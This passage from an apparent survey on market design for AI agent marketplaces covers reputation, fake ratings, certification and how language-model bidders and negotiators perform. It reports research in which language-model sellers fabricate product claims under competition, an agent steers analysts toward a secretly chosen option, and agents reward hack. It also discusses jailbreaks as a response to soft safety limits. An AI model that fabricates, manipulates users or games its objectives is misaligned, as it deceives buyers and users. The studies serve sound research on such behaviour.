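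*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that this burden on honest newcomers is hard to avoid. In its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each period. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Newcomers replace a share α of the population each period. If names are permanent, people can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous period, and nobody gains by cheating as long as α is at most 1/2.

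When participants can take new names for free, full cooperation is still possible if everybody would permanently stop cooperating the first time anyone cheated. But then a single mistake or malicious participant would end cooperation across the market. A more robust convention lets established participants take advantage of newcomers some of the time. The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of the population replaced each period, or about 0.95 when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick show that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large, α is below 0.3, and mistakes are rare but do happen.

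In this model, the harm from newcomers' dues also depends on who receives them. If newcomers start with small, low-stakes jobs, nobody receives what they forgo. A discount on the first job does less harm than such a probation period because the buyer benefits from it.

An entry fee serves the same purpose as dues, but participants differ in how much they value money. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, the wealthy value a unit of money one-hundredth as much as the poor do. Cheating once gains a participant 1, so the fee must exceed 100 to deter the wealthy. A lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10, so the poor would not pay the fee.

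Their preferred solution is a permanent identifier, which an intermediary issues once per person in each market. The intermediary checks that the applicant has never had one, but signs the identifier in a way that hides whose it is. Participants distrust anyone without one, so using it commits the holder to a single record. This would meet the objection that verifying owners exposes those who need anonymity. An agent marketplace would have to issue one identifier per owner, not per agent, and find some way to recognise when the same person is behind several companies.

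### A penalty based only on complaints

Permanent names help only if bad conduct leaves a record, but an operator often can't tell whether a seller lied. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) design a penalty for a platform that can observe only complaints. Their sellers are language models that write product listings with their rivals' listings in view. An added claim counts as fabricated if the product's full record does not support it.

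Even when the models were told to be honest, fabrication rates under competitive pressure stayed between 63 and 80 per cent. Language-model buyers offered little protection, since they chose a listing with one invented feature over the honest version at least 80 per cent of the time.

The platform gives each seller a reputation *r* between 0 and 1. A lower reputation means fewer sales. Reputation recovers gradually, but in each round the platform subtracts

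*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *D* is the seller's complaint rate and *c* sets the overall severity. Yang and colleagues call this rule CARP, for Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty.

The allowance τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, about 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform ignores complaint rates up to about 7.5 per cent. The factor λ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise them less and so complain less often when misled. With λ = 3.6 and a complaint rate of 17.5 per cent, the penalty is 0.46*c* for a seller with a reputation of 1 and 0.28*c* for a seller with a reputation of 0.5.

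Yang and colleagues built markets of 30 merchants from the catalogues of real brands and ran them with four models from 2024 and 2025. They scored each penalty rule by adding the share of buyers who were still misled to the share of sales that honest sellers lost to false complaints. CARP scored best with all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 96 per cent under three established reputation rules, and 91 per cent under a flat penalty.

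In that comparison, however, every merchant also had a second component, called SPARC (Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction). Whenever a merchant's score fell, the program added a note to the merchant's context saying that its last change to the listing was hurting it and should be reversed. A version with memory kept a reminder there for the rest of the run.

In a separate experiment, merchants that received a neutral note as long as SPARC's fabricated about as much with the CARP penalty as without it. Replacing the neutral note with SPARC's, with memory, cut fabrication by about 0.6 on a 0-to-1 scale for the two models that lied most, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two. Without memory, the merchants went back to fabricating as soon as their reputations recovered.

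Yang and colleagues attribute this to self-interest, since the merchants lied when lying carried no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales. Their experiment does not establish that, because no group received the SPARC note without a penalty, and the merchants may only have been obeying an instruction to undo their last change. Their interpretation is supported by the fact that fabrication stayed near 0.5 when every prompt included an explanation of its link to lost sales, so the models did not obey every warning.

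The more serious problem for an open marketplace is that the operator does not control what goes into an outside agent's context. The operator can send the note, but the agent's maker can filter it out. The operator would then have to rely on the lower reputation alone to steer buyers away from a seller that keeps lying, and the welfare comparison does not measure how well that works.

Another weakness is that a rival could deliberately file false complaints, which the simulation treats only as random mistakes. An honest seller with 200 sales would expect ten mistaken complaints and could have 15 before losing any reputation. Six malicious complaints on top of the expected ten would exceed that limit, and top-rated sellers lose the most reputation for each excess complaint. The platform also has to estimate the normal rate of mistaken complaints from its most honest-looking sellers. This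 works if near-honest sellers are the largest group, which is doubtful in a market where most models fabricate.

Sellers that exploit the allowance seem easier to contain. A seller that calculated perfectly could stay just below it and mislead only about 2 per cent of buyers, or 12.5 per cent if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The language models that Yang and colleagues told to try this exceeded the allowance and lost their reputations. But the simulated sellers could not re-register, which a seller with a ruined score would do if newcomers started with a better one. A deposit can deter deception even when the seller has no future in the market. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 people in which staking money on advertising claims limited deception.

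### What ratings on ERC-8004 are worth

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, a field study from June 2026, Xiong, Li and colleagues examine a system where identities and ratings are almost free. They collected every identity and rating recorded under ERC-8004 on Ethereum and on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The data cover about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

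The contract stops an agent's owner from rating it, but it checks only the wallet address, so the owner can still rate the agent from a new wallet. To find such reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it. They flagged groups of reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same address and recalculated the agents' scores without those reviewers' ratings.

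| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Share of rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A common source of money suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it, because an exchange that pays thousands of customers from one wallet would also link them. The figures therefore depend on how well the method screens out such wallets. Other evidence also suggests common ownership. The largest groups moved from agent to agent, giving similar scores with the same templates, and on BSC, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings.

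Flagged reviewers sometimes pushed scores down. Among agents that kept some valid ratings, the typical score had been 11 points too high on Ethereum but 9.1 points too low on BSC. Xiong and colleagues did not determine whether anyone on BSC was trying to harm competitors.

On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with no evidence of a transaction, neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Many ratings also could not be compared with one another, because the standard lets reviewers record anything from a score out of 100 to an agent's revenue in dollars.

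The contract's summary function takes a plain average of the ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would prevent that, but most agents have so few ratings that one or two fakes could still change their averages noticeably. For an agent with two ratings, a single fake rating of 100 could raise the average from 85 to 90.

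On Base, the median cost of raising an agent's rating above 90 was $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in payments. A provider that can repair its rating for a fraction of a cent has almost nothing to lose by cheating, however much future business it expects. The standard's designers left others to filter the ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no working system that did so adequately.

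They recommend replacing the average with a median, limiting the influence of each reviewer and each group of reviewers funded from the same source, and requiring evidence of a real transaction. Proof of payment would not be enough, because an owner can pay its own agent from another wallet and get the money back. Such proof would help more if the operator took a commission. At 5 per cent, each fake review of a 70-dollar job would cost 3.50 dollars, over a thousand times the present cost on Base.

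### When a maker would pay for a certificate

Ratings cannot help a buyer judge an agent that has just arrived. Its maker could instead pay a third party to examine the agent and vouch for it. (A statistical certificate, which bounds how much an agent could gain by lying, is something else.)

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this choice for agents that operate inside a user's account on a platform, such as a shopping site. The platform can shut out an uncertified agent at will. It cannot refuse a certified one merely because it is a machine. The maker applies for a certificate if

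*R* − *C* − *F* − *k* ≥ *N*,

where *R* is what the agent earns with protected access, *C* the cost of building it to the required standard, *F* the certification fee, *k* the cost of compliance, and *N* the best profit it could make without a certificate. If *R* is 100, *C* is 60, *F* is 5, *k* is 10 and *N* is 20, the maker gains 5 by certifying. If the fee rises to 15, it stays uncertified.

Protected access may be worth less than it appears. In the model, it raises the agent's earnings by one sixth of what the user and the agent could produce without the platform's cooperation. This is because the three parties share their gains according to the average amount each adds over the six orders in which they could join, and the agent joins after the user but before the platform in only one of them. In Zhang and Xu's simulation, the standard that was best for the three parties together was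 too costly for makers to meet voluntarily, so they would need subsidies or lower fees. Zhang and Xu chose illustrative parameters for the simulation rather than estimating them from a real platform.

A certificate separates good agents from bad ones if meeting the standard costs careful makers less than careless ones. Suppose a certificate earns a maker an extra 12 and the fee is 4. If compliance costs a careful maker 5 and a careless one 20, only the careful maker applies. But if the certifier accepts a self-assessment that costs a careless maker only 1 to fill in, both will apply. The careless maker may be more eager to apply, because buyers have more reason to doubt it without a certificate.

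Privacy seals appear to have attracted untrustworthy websites more than trustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites with the client list of TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of such seals. He judged the sites using automated tests for junk mail, spyware and similar problems, run by a company whose advisory board he sat on. Of the sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without one. A seal should make a buyer more confident only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. In this sample, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites had a seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites.

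The difference remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. TRUSTe (2006) had rejected an early version of the finding, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. The finding and TRUSTe's reply can both be true, because a certifier may improve every site it accepts and still attract worse sites than average. TRUSTe also checked how sites handled personal information, which the tests covered only in part, but users probably took the seal as a more general assurance.

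### Checking the certifiers

The same calculation applies to a certifier, which has its own reputation to protect. It earns a fee only when it approves an applicant, so it stays strict only if buyers soon stop trusting the seal of a lax certifier. Edelman suggests that buyers learn slowly, which would let a certifier keep benefiting from the reputation its early clients gave it. Of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998, none later failed the tests. Of its 1,554 clients in January 2006, 3.4 per cent failed.

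Stricter checking can work, but it limits how many applicants are certified. BBBOnline, a rival that examined applicants in more detail, had only three untrustworthy sites among 287, though these numbers are too small to show that sites with its seal were more trustworthy than sites without one. It was slow, certified only a few hundred sites, and later closed its privacy programme to new applicants. An agent marketplace that depended on such a certifier would leave most agents uncertified.

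Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for negligent approvals. TRUSTe and BBBOnline both disclaimed responsibility in their terms, so they faced little penalty for a wrong approval. Liability would give certifiers an immediate reason to avoid negligence, but it would also raise fees. Government licensing is another option, though he expects the founders of self-regulating schemes to resist it.

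Zhang and Xu also worry about wrongful refusals, since a certifier influenced by a platform could use an opaque standard to keep competitors out. They call for published standards, reasons for each refusal, a right of appeal, and monitoring after approval.

Edelman's least intrusive proposal is to publish the complaints about certified sites. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and required no changes in response. Publication would have let outsiders judge whether that was reasonable. The experience of ERC-8004 suggests publishing only complaints from verified buyers, since otherwise anyone could invent them. An operator could also send jobs with known answers to certified and uncertified agents, without telling them which jobs are tests, and publish the failure rates for each certifier's clients.

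## When the agent's objective differs from its user's

An agent can pass every test a certifier gives it and still buy the wrong thing for its user. Suppose the wholesaler wants its invoices in a table to find suppliers who have overcharged it. The unit prices must be right, but the product descriptions hardly matter. The wholesaler tells its purchasing agent only to get a table by Friday for no more than 80. The agent was trained with rewards for closing deals, so it takes the first offer below 80 from a provider that promises delivery by Friday.

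What the user wants, what the user tells the agent and what the agent pursues are three different things. Auction theory treats them as one, the bidder's value, and assumes that the bidder knows this value and acts on it. When they differ, a truthful auction can at most elicit an honest report of what the agent pursues.

When an agent's objective differs from its user's, an auction can give the item to a user who values it less. Suppose two users compete for an hour of computing in a second-price auction. The first values the hour at 200, but has an agent that bids half the value its user reports. The second values it at 150 and has an agent that bids the full value. The second user wins and pays 100, and the operator cannot tell from the bids that the first user valued the hour at 200.

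### What a short conversation leaves out

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well AI agents captured their users' taste in books. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude, Anthropic's language model, about what they like to read. An agent built on Claude then traded for each employee with other people's agents. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61 per cent of pairs of books.

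With ten books to rank, the typical agent put about 27 of the 45 pairs in the same order as its user did, five more than it would have by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but given two of these books at random, the agent would still choose the one its user liked less 39 per cent of the time. The agents traded well, according to Anthropic, and the market fell short mostly because of what they did not know about their users.

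A truthful mechanism would not have supplied the missing information. Suppose the agents pick books one at a time in a random order. Whatever the others do, each agent does best by picking the remaining book it ranks highest, so the rule is truthful in dominant strategies. But an agent with a poor ranking would still follow that ranking honestly and pick the wrong book for its user.

Some users will knowingly leave a gap between their agent's objective and their own. Shahidi and colleagues describe people who use agents as trading decision quality against the effort the agent saves them. Few people would spend an hour describing their taste to get a better paperback. The wholesaler has more at stake and should be willing to explain more, but it may not realise that the agent doesn't know which columns matter.

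In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but a second snowboard is worth much less than the first. A single question would have prevented the purchase, but the agents had no contact with their users once trading began. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, citing sources of the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has since consulted law firms about standards for negotiating agents, including when an agent should go back to its user. Asking the user takes up some of the time the agent is meant to save.

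Asking users what they want works best when they have a settled preference. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an Anthropic experiment in which the agent changed what its users wanted. Fifty specialists in causal analysis used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost. The agent argued for whichever option a secret coin toss selected, and it was instructed not to mislead anyone.

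The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent without its influence. When the agent disagreed with an opinion an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched in 60 per cent of cases. Later, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15 per cent mentioned where the arguments came from. The researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences, so ordinary agents may have much less influence.

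Even a weaker effect would be a problem for mechanism design, which assumes that a participant's type is fixed before the mechanism starts. If an agent's maker has a stake in one of two acceptable providers, the agent can persuade its user to ask for that provider. The user would then check the purchase against their own wishes and find nothing wrong.

### The same instructions with a stronger model

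Project Deal tested the effect of changing only the model while the user and the instructions stayed the same. Claude interviewed 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each participant's agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants carried out the 186 deals from one of the Opus-only copies, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

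In the mixed markets, users with Opus completed about two more deals than users with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four copies. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

The people who did worse did not seem to notice. Participants rated the Opus deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. User ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent bargains, even when they are all genuine.

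Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for items that sold, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. The agents could follow instructions. One participant asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout its haggling over a bike.

According to Clubic, Project Swap later produced a similar result with 201 participants. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher than cooperative ones, while Opus agents scored 0.12 points higher than Haiku agents. These scores used Claude's ranking of the books, so they measure how well an agent pursued what Claude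 thought its user wanted.

Both experiments are better evidence about skill than about loyalty, because all the agents came from one maker, which had no stake in who got the snowboard. How much skill matters also depends on the market's rules. A stronger model can get a better price for the same item by haggling, but in a second-price auction the best bid is what the item is worth to the user, and a weaker model only has to submit it. A truthful mechanism might therefore remove much of Opus's advantage, if both models knew what their users wanted.

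### What a user gains by misleading its own agent

When an agent handles honest instructions badly, its user may do better by giving false ones. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) calculates how much the user can gain by doing so.

Suppose a user values an item at 200 in a first-price auction, and the only rival's bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 300. A bid of *b* (up to 300) wins with probability *b*/300, so the user's expected gain is

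(200 − *b*) × *b*/300.

The user's average gain is largest at *b* = 100, where the user wins a third of the time and keeps 100 from each win, for an average of 33.3. A bid of 200 wins more often but earns nothing, because the user pays the item's full value.

Suppose the item is worth 200 to the user. If the agent bids whatever value the user reports, the user gains nothing by reporting 200 but can gain 33.3 by reporting 100. If the agent instead bids half the reported value, an honest report produces the best bid, so the user cannot do better by lying.

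Dube's general result uses a quantity called within-range regret. Let π(*t*) be the action the agent takes when its user reports type *t*. An action is reachable if some report would produce it. Let *U*(*m*; *t*) be the expected utility of a user of type *t* when its agent takes action *m* and all the other users report honestly to their agents. The within-range regret is

*W*(*t*) = max *U*(*m*; *t*) − *U*(π(*t*); *t*),

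where the maximum is over the reachable actions *m*. The theorem states that the most a user of type *t* can gain by misreporting to its own agent is exactly *W*(*t*).

The proof uses the fact that the user's report is its only influence on the agent. The possible reports lead to all the reachable actions and no others, so choosing the best report is the same as choosing the best reachable action. *W*(*t*) is the user's payoff from that action minus its payoff from an honest report. Reporting honestly is a best choice exactly when this difference is zero.

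An agent can suit one auction but not another. The table gives the user's expected gain when the user's value is 200 and the rival's bid has the same distribution as before.

| Agent's rule | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Bids the reported value | Honest report gains 0; reporting 100 gains 33.3 | Honest report gains 66.7, the most possible |
| Bids half the reported value | Honest report gains 33.3, the most possible | Honest report gains 50; reporting 400 gains 66.7 |

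The theorem nearly restates its own definition, and Dube claims only to generalise earlier results, such as Kolumbus and Nisan's work on misreporting to bidders that learn. It is still useful because it separates two ways an agent can fail. Ordinary regret compares the agent's action with every action the mechanism allows, while within-range regret compares it only with the actions the user could induce by changing the report. Suppose an agent bids 60 no matter what its user says. The user gains 140 × 60/300 = 28, which is 5.3 less than the best bid would earn, but the within-range regret is zero because no report changes the bid. Within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58 per cent of 60,000 randomly generated games.

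A within-range regret of zero therefore doesn't prove that an agent serves its user. An agent that always buys from its maker's sister company, whatever the instructions, gives its user no reason to use it. Its within-range regret would still be zero, because the user would gain nothing by lying to it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent follows a fixed rule and that users can report their type in full. A user may not know the rule well enough to find the best lie, and may not even be able to give a full report. In Project Swap, five minutes of honest conversation left participants' agents guessing about many of the books.

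### Why constraints can reward exaggeration

Makers and operators often limit what an agent may do, through spending limits, filters or safety training. Suppose the agent bids half the reported value, which suits the first-price auction. The operator now adds a soft cap, under which only 40 per cent of any amount above 40 counts. A bid of *b* above 40 reaches the auction as

40 + 0.4 × (*b* − 40).

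With the cap, a user with a value of 200 who reports it honestly gets a bid of 64 instead of 100, and its expected gain falls from 33.3 to 29.0. If it reports 380 instead, the agent bids 190, the cap reduces this to 100, and the user's expected gain returns to 33.3. Before the operator added the cap, honest reporting was the user's best strategy with this agent.

Dube proves that this conflict is general. Take the best action that the user could reach before the constraint, and assume that only one action is best. A constraint may have any of these properties:

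- It is binding if an honest user no longer gets that action.
- It is truthful if honest reporting is still the user's best choice.
- It is capability-preserving if some report, honest or not, still produces that action.

A constraint that only removes actions cannot be truthful, capability-preserving and binding at once. If it is truthful and capability-preserving, some report still produces the best action, and since the constraint adds no actions, nothing available is better. Honest reporting is the user's best choice, so it must earn as much as this action does. No other action earns that much, so an honest report must produce the best action, which means the constraint is not binding.

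Each of the following constraints gives up a different property. All figures are for a user whose value is 200 and an agent that bids half the reported value.

| Constraint | Bid after an honest report | Gain from honesty | Gain from the best report | Property given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at 120 | 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | Binding |
| Soft cap above 40 | 64 | 29.0 | 33.3 | Truthful |
| Hard cap at 40 | 40 | 21.3 | 21.3 | Capability-preserving |

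A constraint can also leave an honest user with a loss that lying would only partly recover. If the operator combined the soft cap with a hard limit of 80, an honest user would still gain 29.0, but the most a user could gain by lying would fall to 32.0. Lying would therefore recover 3.0 of the honest user's 4.3 loss, but not the other 1.3. An honest user's loss is always the sum of these two parts. The designer can choose how the loss is divided, but can reduce the total only by letting honest users get closer to their best action.

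Capability here means the best result for the user, so giving it up can be the right choice when the operator has a different goal. If the operator wants to prevent bids of 100, a hard cap at 40 stops them for all users. The soft cap restricts honest users but not those who exaggerate enough.

Dube applies the same reasoning to the safety training of language models. If a model refuses a plain request but gives the user's preferred answer when the request is reworded in a certain way, users have an incentive to find that wording. This would explain why people try to jailbreak models, or get around their safety limits with carefully chosen prompts. But the theorem does not determine how hard the wording is to find, and a safety limit that almost nobody can get around may be good enough.

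These results concern one user at a time and assume that everyone else reports honestly. When agents bid the reported value in a second-price or VCG auction, a capability-preserving constraint need not change who wins or what they pay, because users can inflate their reports until the bids return to their levels before the constraint.

In other markets, the constraint can lower total earnings even when it seems harmless to each participant. Suppose two agents can either share a project or work alone. An agent that works alone earns 3 whatever the other does. If both share, each earns 4, but if only one tries to share, it earns nothing. Against a partner equally likely to do either, sharing earns 2 on average, so working alone is better and a ban on sharing appears harmless. But under the ban the two agents earn 6 between them, when they could have settled on sharing and earned 8.

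### A test on 25 models

In July 2026, Dube tested 25 language models from five providers as bidding agents. Dube instructed each one to maximize its client's expected surplus in a first-price auction, again with a rival bid between 0 and 300. Dube gave each model 25 different reports of the client's value, from 50 to 650, and passed its bids through the soft cap described above without telling the model about it. Dube then calculated which report would have been best for clients with true values of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300.

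With every model, clients earned more on average by exaggerating the value they reported. Seventeen models gave identical results because they bid half the reported value, up to the rival's maximum of 300, for all 25 reports. Averaged over the five true values, the best report to these models was 1.76 times the truth and earned the client 5.79 more than an honest one. An honest client therefore missed out on about 15 per cent of the 37.5 that the best possible bids would earn on average.

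| True value | Best report as a multiple of the true value | Extra gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| 150 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| 200 | 1.88 | 4.32 |
| 250 | 2.00 | 8.67 |
| 300 | 2.00 | 14.40 |

The multiples come from a search over possible reports, and no actual user exaggerated anything. More importantly, Dube chose and imposed the cap, so the test did not measure the safety training of any deployed model. Once a model bids half the value reported to it, the gain from exaggeration follows arithmetically from the cap. The test's new finding is that so many models worked out the right bid for their client.

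The test also accepted reports of up to 650, although no client's value exceeded 300, so clients had plenty of room to exaggerate. If an operator had rejected reports above 300, a client with a value of 300 could not have exaggerated, and would have lost the same amount with no way to recover it.

A small gain from exaggeration in this test does not indicate a good agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the smallest gain, 2.24, because its bids were imprecise to begin with. To check that the incentive did not depend on the first-price format, Dube repeated the test with five of the models in a second-price auction. Honest reporting would have been best without the cap, but with it the best report was still 1.54 times the truth on average.

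Dube also tried letting the same five models take a constraint into account before bidding. In one version, each model chose its bid from a menu of a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four models chose half, which left their clients nothing to gain by lying, while GPT-4o chose three quarters. This is weak evidence that such a design makes a costly limit compatible with honesty, because the menu always included the best bid.

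In another version, the models saw the formula for the cap and had to adjust their bids for it themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this perfectly and Claude Sonnet 5 almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, and the gain available from lying rose to 9.0 for Grok 4.3, 9.5 for GPT-4o and 14.1 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Disclosing a soft cap can therefore leave a model's clients worse off if the model gets the arithmetic wrong. If the model gets it right, it bids 190 so that 100 reaches the auction, and the cap no longer limits spending.

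### Whether an agent has a stable objective

Saying that an agent pursues something suggests that it has a fixed aim. Economists assign a utility function to a participant only if its choices are consistent enough that it appears to be maximizing one. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, a trader could charge it a small fee for each of three swaps and leave it holding what it started with. An agent that picks A from a long list should also pick A, or something equally good, after some of the other options are removed.

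The seventeen models that always bid half the reported value behaved consistently in this sense, at least on one narrow task. A participant maximizing expected surplus would submit the same bids. When Dube gave five of the models the same five reports five times each, every answer matched the earlier one.

GPT-4o was less consistent. When it could name any bid, it bid about half the reported value, but it chose three quarters from a menu that also offered half. With a value of 200, it would bid about 100 in the first format and 150 in the second, which reduces the expected gain from 33.3 to 25. It chose three quarters in 14 of 15 trials with the menu in random order, so option position doesn't explain the result. No single ranking of bids fits both choices unless GPT-4o was indifferent between the two bids, which is unlikely given how regular its answers were. It may have understood the menu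 as a different task, but anyone who inferred its objective from one format would still have mispredicted its choices in the other. The other four models chose half every time, and GPT-4o is an old model, so such inconsistency may be becoming rarer.

A model can also pursue one aim consistently within a task and a different aim in the next. In the experiment with the analysts, the same model argued for yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost depending on a coin toss. An operator who knows which model an agent runs on still doesn't know what the agent will pursue, because the agent's maker can add instructions that nobody else sees.

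Training can also leave an agent with aims that nobody specified. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as prone to reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure is meant to track. It also says that very little is known about how agents behave in complex, real settings with many other agents.

Dube's theorem holds even for an agent with no stable objective in this sense, as long as the agent follows a fixed rule, because the theorem measures results by the user's utility and treats the agent as a rule that turns reports into actions. The usual definition of a truthful mechanism is more demanding when applied to the agent itself, because an agent without consistent preferences has no true type to report. An operator can still assign a test user a value, run the agent in the actual auction, estimate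 from samples how much its bids cost that user, and repeat the test when the model changes. This test can't show whether the agent would understand a real user, because the operator supplies the value that the agent would otherwise have to learn.

Dube recommends that users tell an agent only as much as it needs to take the best action, unless they can be sure that it is loyal. Users cannot currently be sure of this because, according to Dube, every deployment assumes that the agent acts for its user and none certifies that it does.

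## Whether language models play the truthful strategy

An agent can be loyal to its user, know exactly what an item is worth to them, and still submit the wrong bid. Bidding the true value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, but the agent has to work this out from the rules or recognise the auction from its training. If it mistakes the auction for one where winners pay what they bid, it will bid too low, and its user will miss items worth buying.

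People make mistakes in this auction too. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2017 experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, people bid their true value only about half the time and bid above it about 40 per cent of the time.

### Why a rising price is easier than a sealed bid

Li argued that a strategy can be dominant without being obviously dominant. Suppose a bidder values an item at 60 and is tempted to bid 50. If it bids 60, at worst it loses and gains nothing. If it bids 50, at best its rivals all bid zero, so it pays nothing and gains 60. The lower bid looks better when the bidder compares these two outcomes.

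The comparison is misleading because it assumes strong rivals in one case and weak ones in the other. To see that 60 is the right bid, the bidder has to take each possible rival bid in turn and compare how its own bids would do against it, as in the earlier proof.

An ascending clock auction sells the same item without requiring this reasoning. The price starts at zero and rises in small steps, and at each step every bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which its last rival dropped out. A bidder can decide when to leave without thinking about its rivals. If it values the item at 60, leaving at 45 guarantees that it gains nothing, while staying with a plan to leave at 60 gains nothing at worst. Once the price reaches 60, staying longer gains nothing at best and may lead to a loss.

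A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a deviation diverges from honest play, the worst result of honest play is at least as good as the best result of deviating. The clock auction meets this condition but the sealed auction does not, even though honest bidders would get the same result from both, apart from differences caused by the size of the clock's price steps.

### Four models in two formats

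In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether the clock also helps language models. Each auction had three bidders, whose values were random whole numbers from 0 to 49. The clock rose in steps of $0.50, and bidders did not learn when their rivals left. The table shows how far bids were from true values on average, in dollars. A negative number means the model bid too low.

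| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

These averages understate the errors in sealed bids, because high bids offset low ones. The average absolute error in Claude's sealed bids was about 2, and some bids in the test missed the bidder's value by 10 to 20. In the clock auction, losing bidders dropped out within about 0.33 to 1.16 of their value on average, depending on the model.

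The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and these plans suggest why the sealed bids were low. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but not in a second-price auction. GPT-4o seems to have used the same approach whatever the payment rule, since it planned to bid below its value in 66 per cent of plans when the winner paid the highest bid, 68 per cent when the winner paid the second-highest and 60 per cent when the winner paid the third-highest.

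Small errors of this kind cost the user very little. Suppose a bidder with a value of 40 faces two honest rivals whose values are equally likely to be anywhere in the test's range. Bidding 37 reduces its expected gain by less than 2 per cent, because the low bid matters only when the highest rival bid falls between 37 and 40, and winning would then have earned at most 3. Bidding two thirds of its value reduces its expected gain by about a quarter.

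The seller may lose more, since the runner-up's bid sets the price. In a reverse auction for hiring, the equivalent habit would be asking for more than the job costs. If the runner-up in the earlier invoice auction, whose cost is 55, asks for 60, the wholesaler pays the winner 60 instead of 55.

The test does not establish that the clock works because of its obviousness. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment with people in which seeing the price rise and learning when rivals left both improved bidding, while bidding step by step added no significant improvement. The models on the clock never learned when rivals left, so this information can't explain their improvement. But the clock also replaced an open-ended choice of number with a yes-or-no question, which might help by itself.

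A clock auction also costs more to run than a sealed-bid auction. Raising the price from $0 to $49 in steps of $0.50 takes almost a hundred decisions per bidder, and each may require a separate call to a model. An owner could save money by having the model choose an exit price in advance and a simple program leave the auction at that price. But choosing an exit price is the same problem as choosing a sealed bid, so the model might make the original errors again.

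### Explanations that helped and harmed

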